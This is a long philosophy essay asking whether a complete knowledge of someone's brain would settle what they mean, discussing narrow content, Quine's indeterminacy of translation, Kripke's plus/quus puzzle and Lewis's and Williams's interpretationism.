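The philosopher Brian Loar imagined a man called Paul who wrongly believes that the word "cat" names two kinds of animal, and has a separate concept of each. In *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, Pitt adds that one of these kinds is a giant salamander that mimics cats, and that Paul suspects his neighbour of keeping one. When Paul mutters that the cat is stalking crickets again, his aunt takes him to mean an ordinary cat. Loar called the way a person privately conceives of things "psychological content", and held that it is narrow. Paul's word doesn't reveal the psychological content of his thought, but his aunt could discover it by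 asking what sort of animal he has in mind.

Dennett proposed determining narrow content from how a subject would fare in different surroundings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the content of someone's whole outlook is the set of possible environments they are ideally suited to. The method would work for cats and dogs too, since they wouldn't have to answer questions. But it has serious problems, because a baby who jerks its hand away from something hot is suited to a world in which heat does damage, but need not believe that heat does damage. And a woman who believes that a maniac wants to kill her would do better in a world without him. Even if Dennett's proposal fails, though, it shows that narrow content could be discoverable from behaviour.

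To conclude from the narrowness of content that one must look in the brain to find it, one needs the further premise that content depends on differences in internal organisation that make no difference to any disposition. A person's intrinsic properties may fix both her dispositions and her narrow contents, but this leaves open whether her dispositions settle her contents. Similarly, on any given day, a citizen's date of birth fixes her age, whether she is old enough to vote, and her star sign. Someone who knows only her age can work out whether she is old enough to vote, but not her star sign. On the further premise, a person's dispositions don't settle her contents, just as her age doesn't settle her star sign.

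### Two reasoners

Block's conceptual roles seem to supply the premise, because they include causal links between inner sentences, which could differ between people whose outward responses are the same. But Block did not count every internal difference as a difference in role. He excluded differences in the speed of reasoning, for example, and the question is what else he could exclude.

Suppose Ruth and Simon both use "if" as logic textbooks do, so that an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Such a sentence has the same truth conditions as one that uses "not" and "or".

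| It is raining | The path is wet | If it is raining, the path is wet | It is not raining, or the path is wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | False | False |
| False | True | True | True |
| False | False | True | True |

(Most people are fussier about "if". They would not accept "If the moon is made of cheese, the path is wet" merely because the moon is not made of cheese.)

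Ruth's brain has a basic symbol for "if", like Block's arrow. When someone tells her that if it is raining, the path is wet, she stores IT IS RAINING → THE PATH IS WET. When she then learns that it is raining, she moves to THE PATH IS WET in a single step. Simon's brain has no arrow, so when he is told the same thing, he stores NOT (IT IS RAINING) OR THE PATH IS WET. When he learns that it is raining, his brain examines the two alternatives, rules out the first and keeps the second. His brain also keeps a record of the English wording, so he says "if" whenever Ruth would. Ruth's brain pauses so that her answers take as long as his. They accept and reject the same sentences in every situation.

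By Block's test for the arrow, they seem to think the same thing, because Simon's construction has all the effects the test requires. Together with IT IS RAINING, it tends to produce THE PATH IS WET. If he learns that the path is dry, it leads him to conclude that it is not raining. If he wonders whether the path is wet, it prompts him to find out whether it is raining.

The match is less clear for the parts of the sentences. Block says that a word's conceptual role is its contribution to the roles of sentences. Simon's inner sentence contains symbols for "not" and "or" that also occur in many of his other thoughts, and his reasoning includes a step that Ruth's lacks. This extra step is harder to dismiss than a difference in speed, because two people can go through exactly the same inference at different speeds.

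Still, Block's remarks about computers suggest that he could dismiss it. He describes a machine that accepts 3 + 4 in decimal notation, converts the numbers to the binary 11 and 100, adds them to get 111, and displays 7. He says that if we leave out the conversions, we can regard the decimal and binary symbols as having the same computational roles. Simon differs from Ruth in the processing itself and not just the notation, so multiplication is a closer comparison. Block notes that some computers multiply by repeated addition. Suppose one calculator works out 3 × 4 by adding 4 + 4 + 4, while another has a circuit that multiplies directly. Few people would say that the × key means something different on each.

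Hartry Field had a more precise theory, on which two sentences A and B have the same conceptual role if and only if P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every other sentence C. P(A | C) is the probability the person gives to A, supposing C is true. A coherent reasoner will give the "if" sentence and the "not ... or" sentence the same probability on any supposition, because they are true in the same cases. So on Field's theory the extra step makes no difference to conceptual role. Block did not adopt the theory, partly because its roles are not quite causal and it cannot explain how people arrive at new hypotheses. It is also far from how anyone reasons, since Harman calculated that a person with thirty pieces of evidence would have to keep track of a billion conditional probabilities.

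Block's theory is therefore compatible with the missing premise but does not establish it. If similarity of meaning comes in degrees, as he suggested, Ruth's and Simon's thoughts might be very similar without being quite the same. But someone who says this needs a reason to count the remaining difference as one of content rather than just method.

Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, gives a reason to distinguish content from method. She counts two mechanisms as computationally the same if they compute the same mathematical function by the same algorithm, so on her view Ruth and Simon differ computationally. But she argues that computational states do not have their contents essentially. Psychologists assign contents to them to explain how the mechanism carries out some task, such as seeing, in its normal surroundings. An investigator who took this approach might discover from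 their brains that Ruth and Simon reason differently, and still assign the same content to their beliefs about the rain and the path.

Someone who accepts the strong thesis might do better to focus on Simon's extra step. If ruling out NOT (IT IS RAINING) is itself a thought, Simon has a thought that Ruth lacks, even if their beliefs about the path have the same content. But he would mention this thought only if Ruth would claim to have it too, and she would do everything it leads him to do, even without having it. It may be more natural to regard the step as part of the machinery that produces Simon's thoughts, rather than as a thought itself.

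### Fodor's inner sentences and mappings

Fodor's formality condition does not supply the premise either. It requires any difference in content between a person's beliefs to come with a difference in form, but it allows beliefs with the same content to differ in form. In *Introduction to Consciousness and Content*, Balog describes Fodor's view that a concept is individuated by its reference and something like its spelling in the language of thought, not by its role in inference. A good enough scan might reveal that Ruth and Simon have different inner spellings. But Balog sees no particular reason to say that, on this view, the internal part of a concept has its own content.

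On Fodor's mapping account, which treats narrow content as a function from contexts to wide contents, Ruth and Simon probably do not differ in narrow content. If the wide content of their "if" beliefs is just the beliefs' truth conditions, the two functions have the same output for every context, so they are the same function. How someone works out the output does not matter, just as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 define the same function although they call for different steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the algorithm might be more interesting than the function, because a human mind has to be able to carry it out. If narrow contents were algorithms, two people could share all their dispositions and still differ in narrow content. But that would be a new theory of narrow content and would need its own defence.

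For other thoughts, the mapping account does not resolve the dispute. If people's dispositions and surroundings always settle the wide contents of their thoughts, then two people with the same dispositions must have the same function from contexts to wide contents, and an investigator could work it out without a scan. If dispositions and surroundings do not always settle wide content, the functions may differ. Supporters and opponents of the strong thesis disagree about which of these is true.

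### Searle's knowledge of his own meaning

People seem to know what they themselves mean without scanning their brains or watching their own behaviour. John Searle used this point to argue against Quine in his 1987 paper *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*.

Quine denied that there is any fact about whether "gavagai" means rabbit or undetached rabbit part, and he thought the same was true of English words. Hossein Khani quotes his reason in *Quine and First-Person Authority*. With two rival manuals for translating between English and the foreign language, we could translate "rabbit" out of English using one and back using the other, and we might end up with "undetached rabbit part". Searle replied that if this were right, there would be no difference, for him, between meaning a rabbit and meaning a rabbit stage (a brief temporal slice of a rabbit). But Searle knows from his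 own case that there is a difference, so he concluded that Quine's argument refutes the behaviourist assumption it starts from.

Searle also imagined two Frenchmen, Henri and Pierre, who translate an English remark about a rabbit. Henri's translation is about a rabbit stage and Pierre's is about a rabbit part. Searle says both are simply wrong. *Objections to Quine and Davidson* (2020), a university lecture handout, objects that the mistake is obvious only because we already know how to translate the French words for "stage" and "part". The linguist in Quine's example has to decide how to translate all such words at once.

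Hossein Khani thinks that Searle underestimates what he is asking Quine to give up. Quine's behaviourism about language came from his view that all facts are physical, and he openly intended to undermine the traditional notion of meaning. But facts about the brain are physical too, so someone can reject behaviourism about meaning and still hold that all facts are physical.

A more serious problem is that Searle's certainty may show less than he thinks. He can be sure that by "rabbit" he means rabbit, but he uses the same word to state what he means, so the statement would be true even if he used "rabbit" to mean undetached rabbit part. Balog notes that this can explain why reference seems settled in one's own case, if there is nothing more to reference than such truisms. Searle would answer that he can also tell thinking about a rabbit from thinking about its parts. Quine could agree that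 Searle uses "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" differently, and still say that more than one interpretation fits his use of both.

### Loar and the traveller to Twin Earth

Loar's argument from introspection concerns narrow content directly. People seem able to tell, just by reflecting, whether two of their thoughts have the same content. A case from Burge makes the argument clearer. Oscar moves to Twin Earth without realising it. His "water" thoughts are about H2O when he arrives, but after years among lakes of XYZ they seem to be about XYZ. Oscar notices no change. If he can tell by reflection when the content of his thoughts has changed, the content he is aware of must have stayed the same, so it can't be wide.

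Burge replied that people can know what they are thinking without being able to tell whether two of their thoughts have the same content. When Oscar thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", he describes his thought with the same concept of water he uses in having it, so he is right whichever liquid the thought is about. Critics answer that he does not know he is thinking about H2O unless he can rule out that he is thinking about XYZ. Burge's reply still blocks Loar's argument as it stands, because that argument depends on people being able to compare their thoughts, not just know what each one is.

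Loar also denied that brain science could reveal narrow content. According to Balog, he held that mental states are physical but that people can conceive of the same state in two unconnected ways. A neuroscientist might think of pain as the firing of certain nerve fibres, while someone in pain picks it out by how it feels. Similarly, a woman reflecting on her own thought grasps its meaning by having the thought, and a description of her brain would not convey that meaning. If Loar was right, narrow content is in the head but cannot be found by inspecting the brain.

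Balog objects that being directly aware of a meaning does not make that meaning narrow. When Oscar reflects on his thought before he leaves Earth, he might be directly aware of an ordinary thought about H2O. Loar pointed out that people can think about things that do not exist, and that this seems the same to them as thinking about real things. Balog replies that it is quite a leap from there to the conclusion that there is a kind of meaning constituted entirely by internal factors.

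### What it is like to think about rabbits

Loar later tried to fill this gap by tracing narrow content to perceptual experience. He argued that even a brain in a vat could have experiences that seem to present objects, and that other thoughts are directed at objects through their links with such experiences. Pitt argues that sensory experience cannot determine the content of concepts, and that there must also be a distinctive experience of thinking.

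Horgan and Tienson (2002) defend that idea. They claim that the thought that rabbits have tails feels different from the thought that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets. So they reject Quine's view that there is no fact about which of these someone is thinking. An obvious objection is that the thoughts feel different only because different words accompany them. They reply that people often think without words, as when a woodworker deep in a philosophical conversation reaches for a tool in a cabinet. The same words can also go with different experiences. A listener may hear "Visiting relatives can be boring" as a remark about guests or about going to see family.

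Horgan and Tienson then consider phenomenal duplicates, subjects whose conscious lives feel exactly alike from beginning to end. Suppose you seem to see a picture hanging crooked. Your phenomenal duplicate has the same experience, even if it is a brain in a vat. Each experience is accurate only if there is a picture there and it is crooked. They conclude that the two experiences share a kind of content, and they extend the point to conscious beliefs, hopes and wonderings. Their argument for narrow content has two premises.

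1. Much of the content of people's mental states depends only on what their conscious experience is like.
2. What their experience is like depends only on what is going on inside them.
3. So much of the content of their mental states is narrow.

Some philosophers reject the second premise and hold that what an experience is like can depend on the person's surroundings. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that the first premise requires experience and content to vary together in a way that nobody has established. They find this especially doubtful for thoughts that go beyond perception. A thought about a 1,000-sided figure differs in content from a thought about a 999-sided one, but it is hard to find any difference in how they feel apart from the words. *Phenomenology and Perceptual Content* (2019) adds that Horgan and Tienson do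 not make clear enough which kind of content experience is supposed to determine.

Their argument also covers only conscious states. Nora's belief about the milk feels like nothing while she is asleep, so we cannot distinguish it from her other beliefs at that time by how it feels. Horgan and Tienson also accept that people can be wrong about their own experience, so a sincere report of what a thought is like is not infallible evidence of its content.

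If any of these first-person arguments succeeds, a person can sometimes know what she thinks without examining her brain, even when her behaviour would not settle it. She could say that she means rabbits and not their parts, but this would not help anyone else, because someone with the same dispositions and a different thought would say the same. Other people would have to examine her brain, and if Loar was right, they could not find out that way either.

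Neither Ruth nor Simon can tell by introspection whether an inner sentence contains an arrow or the symbols for "not" and "or". If Simon could tell and were willing to say so, he would describe his thinking differently from Ruth, and their dispositions would no longer match. If this difference in symbols were a difference in content, they would have to learn about it from someone who had examined their brains.

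## Would complete knowledge of the brain settle what someone means?

Suppose a scientist did learn everything about Ruth's and Simon's brains. She would know which symbols each brain uses and what each step of their reasoning causes. Many philosophers think this still would not tell her what either of them means. Quine thought there would be no fact left for her to find. Others think some of the relevant facts lie outside the brain, or that believing and meaning are the wrong kind of thing to look for inside it. David Lewis, by contrast, thought the physical facts about a person, together with principles we already accept, largely settle what the person believes, wants and means.

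### Quine and the whole truth about nature

Quine thought that even a brain scan could not tell a field linguist, who otherwise had only behaviour to go on, whether "gavagai" means rabbit or undetached rabbit part. He held that two translation manuals could both fit every physical fact, including the state of every particle in the speaker's brain, and still translate the speaker differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that the indeterminacy of translation "withstands even … the whole truth about nature".

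Robert Williams, in *Permutations and Foster Problems*, describes two interpretations that agree about when every sentence is true but disagree about what the words refer to. In his example, the world's cities are paired off as twins, with London paired with Paris. On the ordinary interpretation, "London" refers to London and "is burning" applies to whatever is burning. On the rival interpretation, "London" refers to Paris and "is burning" applies to any city whose twin is burning. Either way, "London is burning" is true exactly when London is burning.

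Tracing the speaker's word back to London, through the maps she studied and the trains she took, would not refute the rival interpretation. Someone who favours the rival can accept every link in that causal chain and say that a word refers to the twin of the city where the chain ends, which in this case is Paris. The physical facts include the speaker's causal connection to London, but they don't seem to include a further fact that this connection, rather than the more roundabout relation to Paris, is reference.

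The indeterminacy of translation is different from an ordinary lack of evidence. Two physical theories might fit every possible observation, which philosophers call underdetermination. George (2014) explains in *Quine's Indeterminacy* that Quine thought a clear hypothesis about hidden physical events would still be true or false, even if no one could tell which. The problem returns with translation after we have chosen a physical theory. Suppose two translators accept the same physics. One concludes that the speaker accepts it too, while the other attributes to the speaker a strange theory that predicts all the same observations. Quine held that both translations fit everything the speaker is disposed to say. Because the translators already agree about the physical facts, he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

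Noam Chomsky replied that all theories go beyond their evidence, not just those in linguistics, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. He also thought it was a mistake to confuse a science's evidence with its subject. According to The New York Review of Books, he said that calling psychology a behavioural science is like calling physics a science of meter readings. In *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, he criticised Quine for treating a person's language as, roughly, a network of sentences linked to one another and to stimuli. If speakers' minds contain more structure than that, linguists have more to discover than which stimuli prompt which sentences.

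Quine answered that Chomsky had missed the point. Once we accept a physical theory, it settles what the facts are, and none of those facts makes any one translation the correct one. In *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination*, Quine's critics respond that linguistics studies the facts he says don't exist, and his defenders reply that linguists rely on the notion of meaning in dispute.

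Quine was right that Chomsky's comparison does not settle the matter, but he did not show that the neural facts leave translation open. His translators test their manuals only against the speaker's dispositions to assent and dissent. George explains why Quine thought this was enough. For Quine, to say what someone's word refers to is just to match it with a word of ours in a way that accommodates observable behaviour. Anyone who accepts this will think neurons irrelevant from the start. (Quine once suggested identifying assent with activity in muscle fibres, but George points out that observers can rarely see such fibres outside an operating room.)

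Someone who rejects Quine's account of reference can ask whether facts about the brain support one translation manual over others. Perhaps the speaker's brain has a symbol that is active whenever he talks about parts of things but inactive when he says "gavagai". That seems a good reason to translate the word as "rabbit". Quine could correctly object that no law of physics requires a translation to match the brain's processing, but such a requirement might be part of what we mean by "meaning".

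### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke found a related problem in Wittgenstein's later work, which he presented in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that Nora has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she says 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should say 5. Perhaps, he suggests, she has always meant quus, which Kripke defined like this:

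x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every sum Nora has ever done fits both plus and quus. The sceptic doesn't seriously believe that she meant quus, but he asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

She may remember learning to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant something that agrees with counting only when each heap has fewer than 57 marbles. Finding the instructions in her brain would not help, because they would be a finite pattern that the sceptic can interpret in more than one way. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, agreed that one could perversely interpret anything written in a person's brain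 as an instruction to compute a function like quus.

A natural answer is that Nora meant plus because she was disposed all along to say 125. Someone who knew everything about her brain could discover this disposition, which rules out quus as Kripke defined it. But it doesn't rule out a similar function whose threshold is a number so long that she would die before finishing reading it, because she isn't disposed to give any answer to sums that long. Lewis notes that a person faced with such a sum might put his homework aside and complain that it was too hard.

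Kripke had two further objections. First, Nora is disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry when she is tired. If she meant whatever function matched her answers, these wrong answers would count as correct. Second, if she means plus, there is an answer she ought to give, but her dispositions determine only the answer she would give.

Some philosophers still defend dispositions. Jared Warren argued in 2020 that a person can have a disposition to add that is made up of simpler ones. At school, Nora learned to add long numbers one column at a time. Each column has two digits and perhaps a 1 to carry, which makes only 200 combinations (10 × 10 × 2). She is disposed to handle each of these correctly and then move one column to the left. Nothing in the routine depends on how many columns remain. Death would stop her from finishing a very long sum, but it would not show that she had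 been following a different routine. Similarly, a glass packed in foam is still fragile even if it doesn't break when dropped. Tiredness can also interfere with the routine and cause mistakes, but she would usually correct them if she checked her work.

On this reply, evidence from the brain could be useful. A person whose brain checked the length of the numbers and switched to answering 5 above some enormous threshold might behave just like Nora in every sum either could finish. Only examining their brains would reveal the difference. But the sceptic can ask why tiredness counts as interference rather than as part of the rule Nora follows, and he can invent a deviant interpretation of "move one column to the left". The dispositionalist needs a reason to prefer the straightforward description of what Nora's brain is doing. Simplicity could be that reason, but Kripke thought that it only helps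 us choose between hypotheses about what someone means, and can't make one of them true. He concluded that no fact about an individual makes it true that she means plus, and that we can make sense of meaning only by considering her as a member of a community.

### The city Pierre calls Londres

If Putnam was right about Twin Earth, Nora's brain does not settle what some of her thoughts are about, even if it settles which function she computes. In his 1983 postscripts to *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis borrows an example from Kripke. Pierre has heard of a city called "Londres" and thinks it is pretty. The city is London, so he believes that London is pretty. If he had been psychologically exactly the same but in a different situation, the city he had heard of as "Londres" might have been Bristol, and he would have believed that Bristol was pretty.

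If the investigator also knows where Pierre heard the name, and which city the people who used it were talking about, she can work out that he is thinking of London. These extra facts could all be physical. The example therefore shows that she needs to know more than the state of Pierre's brain, but it does not support Quine's claim that the whole truth about nature would leave open what someone means. Lewis also held that the beliefs that govern Pierre's behaviour are the same whichever city he is thinking of, because they are about the city he has heard of under that name.

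Some philosophers think a brain with no history might represent nothing. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) holds that an experience represents something round and reddish if it has the function of responding to such things. He considers an exact duplicate of a woman called Sally that forms by chance in a universe without other living things. If a state gets its function from facts such as its evolutionary history, the duplicate's states have no functions. Williams concludes that when she seems to see a tomato, her experience has no content, although he admits that it takes effort to resist thinking it does.

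### Persons, brains and glosses

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker raised a different objection. They criticised scientists who write that the brain believes, decides or interprets. Believing is something a person does, they argued, so it makes no sense to say that part of a person does it. They called this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

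Even if they are right about how we should talk, facts about the parts may settle facts about the whole. We say that a clock runs slow, not that its mainspring does, but a clockmaker can discover that the clock runs slow by examining its works. Similarly, a neuroscientist could agree that Nora, not her brain, believes there is milk in the fridge, and still hope to learn what she believes by examining her brain.

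Bennett and Hacker make the stronger claim that our criteria for saying that someone believes something lie in what the person says and does. Neuroscientists can find out what normally goes on in the brain when people meet these criteria, but on this view they can't replace the criteria with brain scans. Their view may describe how we now use the word "believe". But doctors revised their criteria for polio after the discovery of the virus, and we may revise our criteria for belief too.

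Frances Egan's objection is about what cognitive scientists find when they study the brain. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she distinguishes a representation's content from its vehicle, the physical state that has the causal effects. She describes a device that adds. We pair its physical states with numbers so that going into the state for *n* and then the state for *m* causes it to go into the state for *n* + *m*. The states and the causal transitions are in the device, but we supply the mapping to numbers, and Egan observes that mappings are easy to come by.

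She applies this to a theory by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, who divide reaching for an object into three computations.

1. The brain computes the position of the hand from the angles of the joints and signals from the muscles.
2. It subtracts the hand's position from the target's position to get the displacement the hand needs.
3. It converts this displacement into changes in the angles of the joints.

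The second computation is the subtraction of one vector from another. A sailor who knew the positions of his ship and a buried treasure relative to his home port could use the same calculation to plot a course to the treasure. The mathematical description therefore explains what the mechanism does without specifying that it is about hands or cups. Egan calls this further content a gloss that theorists add, and the appropriate gloss depends partly on what they want to explain. In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she defends a general account of this kind, in which mental representation does not require a special relation between a brain state and what it represents.

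Lewis would have agreed that content is not an ingredient of the brain. According to *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023), Lewis thought of contents as labels that help us keep track of the causal roles of mental states, much as numbers help us keep track of temperatures. Once we have chosen the Celsius scale, the motion of the molecules in a room determines that its temperature is 20 degrees, even though the number 20 is not itself in the room. Likewise, content could be a label that we apply, with physical facts determining which label is correct.

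Egan could reply that theorists have more freedom in applying a gloss than in reading a thermometer. That is plausible for the mechanism that subtracts vectors, since its states need not be about hands at all, but less plausible for Nora's belief about the milk, which she had before any theorist studied her. The theorists who supply the gloss also have beliefs and purposes, and if all content were a gloss, someone would have to explain where their content came from.

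### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) wanted to derive what an imaginary subject, Karl, believes, wants and means from the physical facts about him. These facts include how Karl moves, what light and sound he absorbs, the mass and charge of each of his particles, his physical history, and how all these things depend on one another. Lewis presupposed that two Karls physically alike in all these ways could not differ in what they thought, and asked which principles connect the physical facts with the mental ones.

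He proposed six such principles, drawn from what he called our general theory of persons, a body of common sense that most of us take for granted.

| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation of Karl |
|---|---|
| Charity | He believes and wants what he ought to, by our lights, allowing for the life he has led |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons to move as he does |
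| Truthfulness | If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, he wants to say it only when one is, and expects the same of others |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
| Manifestation | He is normally disposed to say what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Davidson's interpreter starts with the sentences a speaker holds true, but Lewis preferred to leave language until later. He would first use Karl's movements and the evidence Karl has received to work out Karl's beliefs and desires. If Karl's arm goes up, he should have beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea. Charity allows for differences in upbringing, so Karl may have learned to like raw eel. Lewis would then work out what Karl's sentences mean from what Karl wants and expects when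 he talks to people.

None of the six principles mentions neurons. The imaginary knower has information about every particle in Karl's brain, but under the principles this information serves mainly to establish how Karl moves, what he is disposed to say and what evidence he has had. Lewis deliberately excluded scientific discoveries that go beyond common sense, because he thought a theory based on them would no longer be about what people ordinarily call belief and desire.

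Lewis admitted that the principles might leave some questions open. He conceded to Quine that knowing when each of Karl's sentences was true would not determine what the individual words meant. He also allowed that some people, such as a compulsive thief with confused desires, might fit several interpretations about equally well but none perfectly. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and disagree about what Karl believed. He said that if anyone proved that the principles allowed this, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the principles. This makes his optimism hard to refute, because he could respond to any counterexample by looking for another principle.

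### What naturalness adds

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis himself described a problem of this kind. He argued that perverse interpretations could pass if we required only that an interpretation fit the causal roles of Karl's inner states. Under that requirement, for example, a state that we interpret as an intention to raise a hand must usually cause the hand to go up, and Karl's beliefs and desires must cause the right intentions.

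Two possible worlds differ only in what happens on a distant planet that Karl never observes. He has the same evidence and does the same things in both. The table shows how likely Karl thinks each world is, and how good he thinks it would be, under each interpretation.

| Interpretation | People there flourish | People there suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Probability 0.3, value 10 | Probability 0.1, value −10 |
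| Perverse | Probability 0.1, value −10 | Probability 0.3, value 10 |

The perverse interpretation swaps the pairs of numbers. On both interpretations, the two worlds have a total probability of 0.4 and an average value, weighted by probability, of (0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) ÷ 0.4 = 5. Only these totals and averages matter to Karl's decisions, because no action or evidence of his distinguishes the two worlds. So both interpretations predict the same behaviour, even though he wants strangers to suffer only on the perverse one. Lewis simplified Karl's psychology a great deal, but conjectured that a more realistic version would have the same result.

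The principle of charity rules out the perverse interpretation because Karl's life has given him no reason to want strangers to suffer. Lewis thought that charity depends on a distinction between more and less natural properties. Things that share a natural property, such as having the same electric charge, really are alike, while things that share an unnatural property may have little in common. Other things being equal, charity requires interpreting people as thinking about more natural properties. For example, we should interpret Karl as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a life that is long unless he was born on a Monday, and that lasts an even number of weeks if he was.

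Lewis used the same idea to answer Kripke's sceptic. Someone who adds large numbers is going on in the same way as before, whereas quus has an extra clause that makes its cases less alike. If all the facts about Nora fit both functions, she means plus by default. To mean quus, she would have to say or think something that counted against the more natural interpretation. In Lewis's view, what someone means is whatever the best interpretation assigns, and naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation the best. He is therefore not using simplicity merely as a guide to some further fact, which was what Kripke objected to.

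This answer assumes that cases of adding are objectively more alike than cases of quus, which a follower of Quine can deny. And if Lewis is right, an investigator would not find the deciding fact by looking more closely at Nora's brain, because on his view the constraint concerns the content and not the thinker. Knowing everything about the brain could settle what Nora means only for someone who also knew which properties are natural and that interpretations should favour them.

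### A belief that Karl never shows

In the postscripts, Lewis gave the inside of the head a larger role. He considered a Texas Instruments calculator in which a certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 stored in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that model. Lewis thought we should say that the number is stored there even in a defective calculator, where the same state has different effects.

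People might be similar. Suppose a certain brain state plays the role of believing oneself a fool in most people. Karl could be in that state although a fault prevents it from playing that role in him. According to Lewis, Karl would then believe that he is a fool, even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include this belief. Nobody could discover this belief just by watching and questioning him. An investigator would have to find the state in his brain and know what it does in other people.

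This seems to provide what the strong thesis needs. Suppose that Karl has a neighbour with the same surroundings, history and dispositions who is not in that brain state. Karl would believe that he was a fool, and the neighbour might have no such belief about himself. But the case depends on human brains being quite similar. Lewis acknowledged that people might differ so much inside that Karl was in effect the only member of his kind, in which case comparing him with other people would make little difference. Some will also doubt that a state with none of the usual effects of a belief is a belief at all. Lewis took this worry seriously, and required that a belief lack its usual effects only in exceptional cases.

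### Williams's most rational interpretation

Williams has developed Lewis's approach further. In a 2021 summary of his book *The Metaphysics of Representation*, he divides representation into three layers. The first covers perception and intention, which he explains by function. A thermostat's sensor represents a room's temperature because its function is to respond to that temperature, and he thinks human perceptual states represent in roughly the same way.

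Beliefs need a different explanation because they can be false even when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, Sally believes on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, but it falls down. Williams holds that the correct interpretation of her beliefs and desires is the one that makes her most rational, given what she perceives and does. Words then get their meanings from thoughts by convention.

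Williams counts people as rational only if they are consistent and draw sensible conclusions from evidence. This allows him to explain Lewis's preference for natural properties instead of assuming it. If Sally's thoughts were about bizarre properties that explain nothing, the generalisations she drew from her observations would be bad explanations. Interpreting her as thinking about ordinary properties, such as being red, makes her a better reasoner.

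Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, doubts that this kind of rationality helps to fix what people think. We can easily imagine a completely amoral person and, with a little more effort, someone who never learns from experience, and we can understand what they believe and want. It is much harder to imagine someone who fails to make even the simplest deductions. Chalmers prefers the view that thoughts inherit content from perception. If Sally can see that two things are a metre apart, she can use the same notion of distance to think about things too far away to see. Williams replies that his account of function gives content to a whole perceptual state, and would be hard to extend to the part that stands for distance, because deviant relations could fit that part's function equally well.

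Williams treats facts about when beliefs and actions are justified as a basic ingredient of his theory, in addition to the physical facts. Even a scientist who knew everything about Sally's brain, history and surroundings would therefore need to know these facts to interpret her. Chalmers points out that a fully naturalistic version of the theory would have to explain rationality in other terms, which he calls a huge task in itself.

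Williams does think that the brain's hidden organisation matters. Adam Pautz had argued that the correct interpretation should depend only on facts that are not hidden, such as Sally's conscious experiences, her actions and the sentences she accepts. He imagined twins who matched Sally in all these respects but whose hidden processes ran on a neural network or even an immaterial soul. Williams had originally required each belief to correspond to its own inner state. He gives up this requirement in *Reply to Critics* and accepts that such twins could share Sally's beliefs. But he thinks a twin whose behaviour was produced by a giant lookup table like Block's would not have Sally's beliefs, even if she had Sally's conscious experiences.

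On his revised view, a thinker's inner organisation determines what kind of interpretation is appropriate. If Sally thinks in something like sentences, an interpretation has to assign contents to the word-like parts of her inner states. If she thinks in something like maps, it has to treat those states as maps. The correct interpretation is the most rational one of the appropriate kind. Investigators therefore have to know how Sally's mind organises information before they can tell which interpretations to compare, and they can't learn that from a theory of interpretation.

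## Can evidence about processing show what a word means?

If an interpreter needs to know how a mind organises information, someone has to find that out from evidence. The British philosopher Gareth Evans considered how to do this for a very small language. It has ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O", and each of its 100 sentences combines one predicate with one name. "a" refers to John and "b" to Harry, while "F" means bald and "G" means happy, so "Fa" means that John is bald.

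One theory of this language lists the 100 sentences with their meanings. Another has 21 clauses. Ten specify whom the names refer to, ten specify what the predicates apply to, and one specifies that a sentence is true if its predicate applies to the person named. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories.

Quine doubted that a speaker whose behaviour fits two such theories equally well could be guided by one and not the other. In his view, a rule guides someone only if she knows it and could state it, as a student of French might know a rule from a textbook. Ordinary speakers can't state the rules of their language, so he thought we could say only that both theories fit their behaviour.

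Evans answered that the theories make different claims about what causes the speaker's understanding. If the shorter theory describes her, a single state explains how she responds to all ten sentences containing "a", whereas if the list does, there are ten separate states. Martin Davies developed this into a requirement that the causal structure inside the speaker mirror the way the theory derives the meanings of sentences. Evans and Davies needed only this causal structure, but Wright (1986) describes a more demanding view, which he finds in Dummett, that speakers literally know the clauses of such a theory, though mostly without realising it.

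### Learning, loss and wiring

Suppose the speaker learns a new name, "k", from the sentence "Fk" alone. If she works from the parts, she should now understand "Gk" and the other eight sentences with "k" too. If she works from a list, she has to learn each one separately. The two kinds of speaker should also forget differently. One who works from the parts and forgets whom "a" refers to will stop understanding all ten sentences with "a" at once, while one who works from a list could forget what "Fa" means and still understand "Ga".

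An observer could collect all this evidence by watching and questioning the speaker. The speaker's behavioural dispositions include what she would do after a lesson but not what she would do after a stroke, because a stroke acts on her brain directly. Two speakers could therefore share all their behavioural dispositions and still be impaired differently by the same brain injury.

Even patterns of learning and loss might not show whether a speaker uses a list or works from the parts. A speaker with a list could have a mechanism that fills in nine more entries whenever she learns one and erases ten whenever she forgets one. To tell the two kinds of speaker apart, an investigator might have to trace the causes inside the speaker's brain.

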